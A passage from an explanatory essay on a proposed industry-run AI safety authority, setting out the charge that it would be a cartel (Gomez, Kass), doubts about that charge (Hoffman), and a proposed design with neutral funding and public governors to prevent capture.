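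The same certificate could become a barrier. If banks and governments bought only certified models, a voluntary standard would be compulsory in practice. Whoever wrote it could then disadvantage rivals without naming them, for instance by requiring developers to fix flaws after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this quickly, but an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people replace the old one.

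*Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, by Cohere's chief executive Aidan Gomez, makes the most detailed case against the plan. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the three companies' approach a cartel. He compares it to the SEC's 1975 decision to recognise three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. By his account, there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. He also points to European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and repair.

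Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with all three companies and its framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. But whatever his motives, the credit-rating example shows that a safety or quality standard can protect established firms and still fail at its purpose. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive with less obvious reason to defend Cohere, has also called the leading companies' proposals "cartel-like", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

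Hoffman (2026, *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*) doubts that a cartel would last, because technology executives are so competitive and Zuckerberg does not want to join one. The authority's reported scope also counts against the simplest version of the charge. 李 writes that the first assessments will probably not cover Meta or many open-model developers, so the founders would first impose the rules on themselves. However, the authority would decide which models count as frontier models, and could later bring in companies that had no part in writing the standards. Judging by Kimi K3, this could happen quickly, because an outside company's model may cross a capability threshold within months.

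The loss of the federal supervisor matters for both sides of this argument, because an SEC-backed body could have compelled a careless developer to take part, and a small company could have appealed to the government against an unfair rule. Neither is possible under the private version. Coordinating a slowdown, as Hassabis had suggested, would also be legally risky for its founders because antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors.

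Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a way to use AI companies' money without letting the companies control the rules. Neutral funders would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. Companies would have to commit to both funding and model access, including access to unreleased models, in one multi-year agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats. FINRA already gives public governors a majority over industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that those governors' interests can shift over time, so the board's composition is not enough by itself.

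This design would answer much of Gomez's objection, but it needs a neutral funder with a lot of money, and none has publicly come forward. If the three companies launch the authority without one, a first standard that all three already meet and open-weight developers can't meet would support the charge of capture. A first standard that forced Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a release would be good evidence against it.
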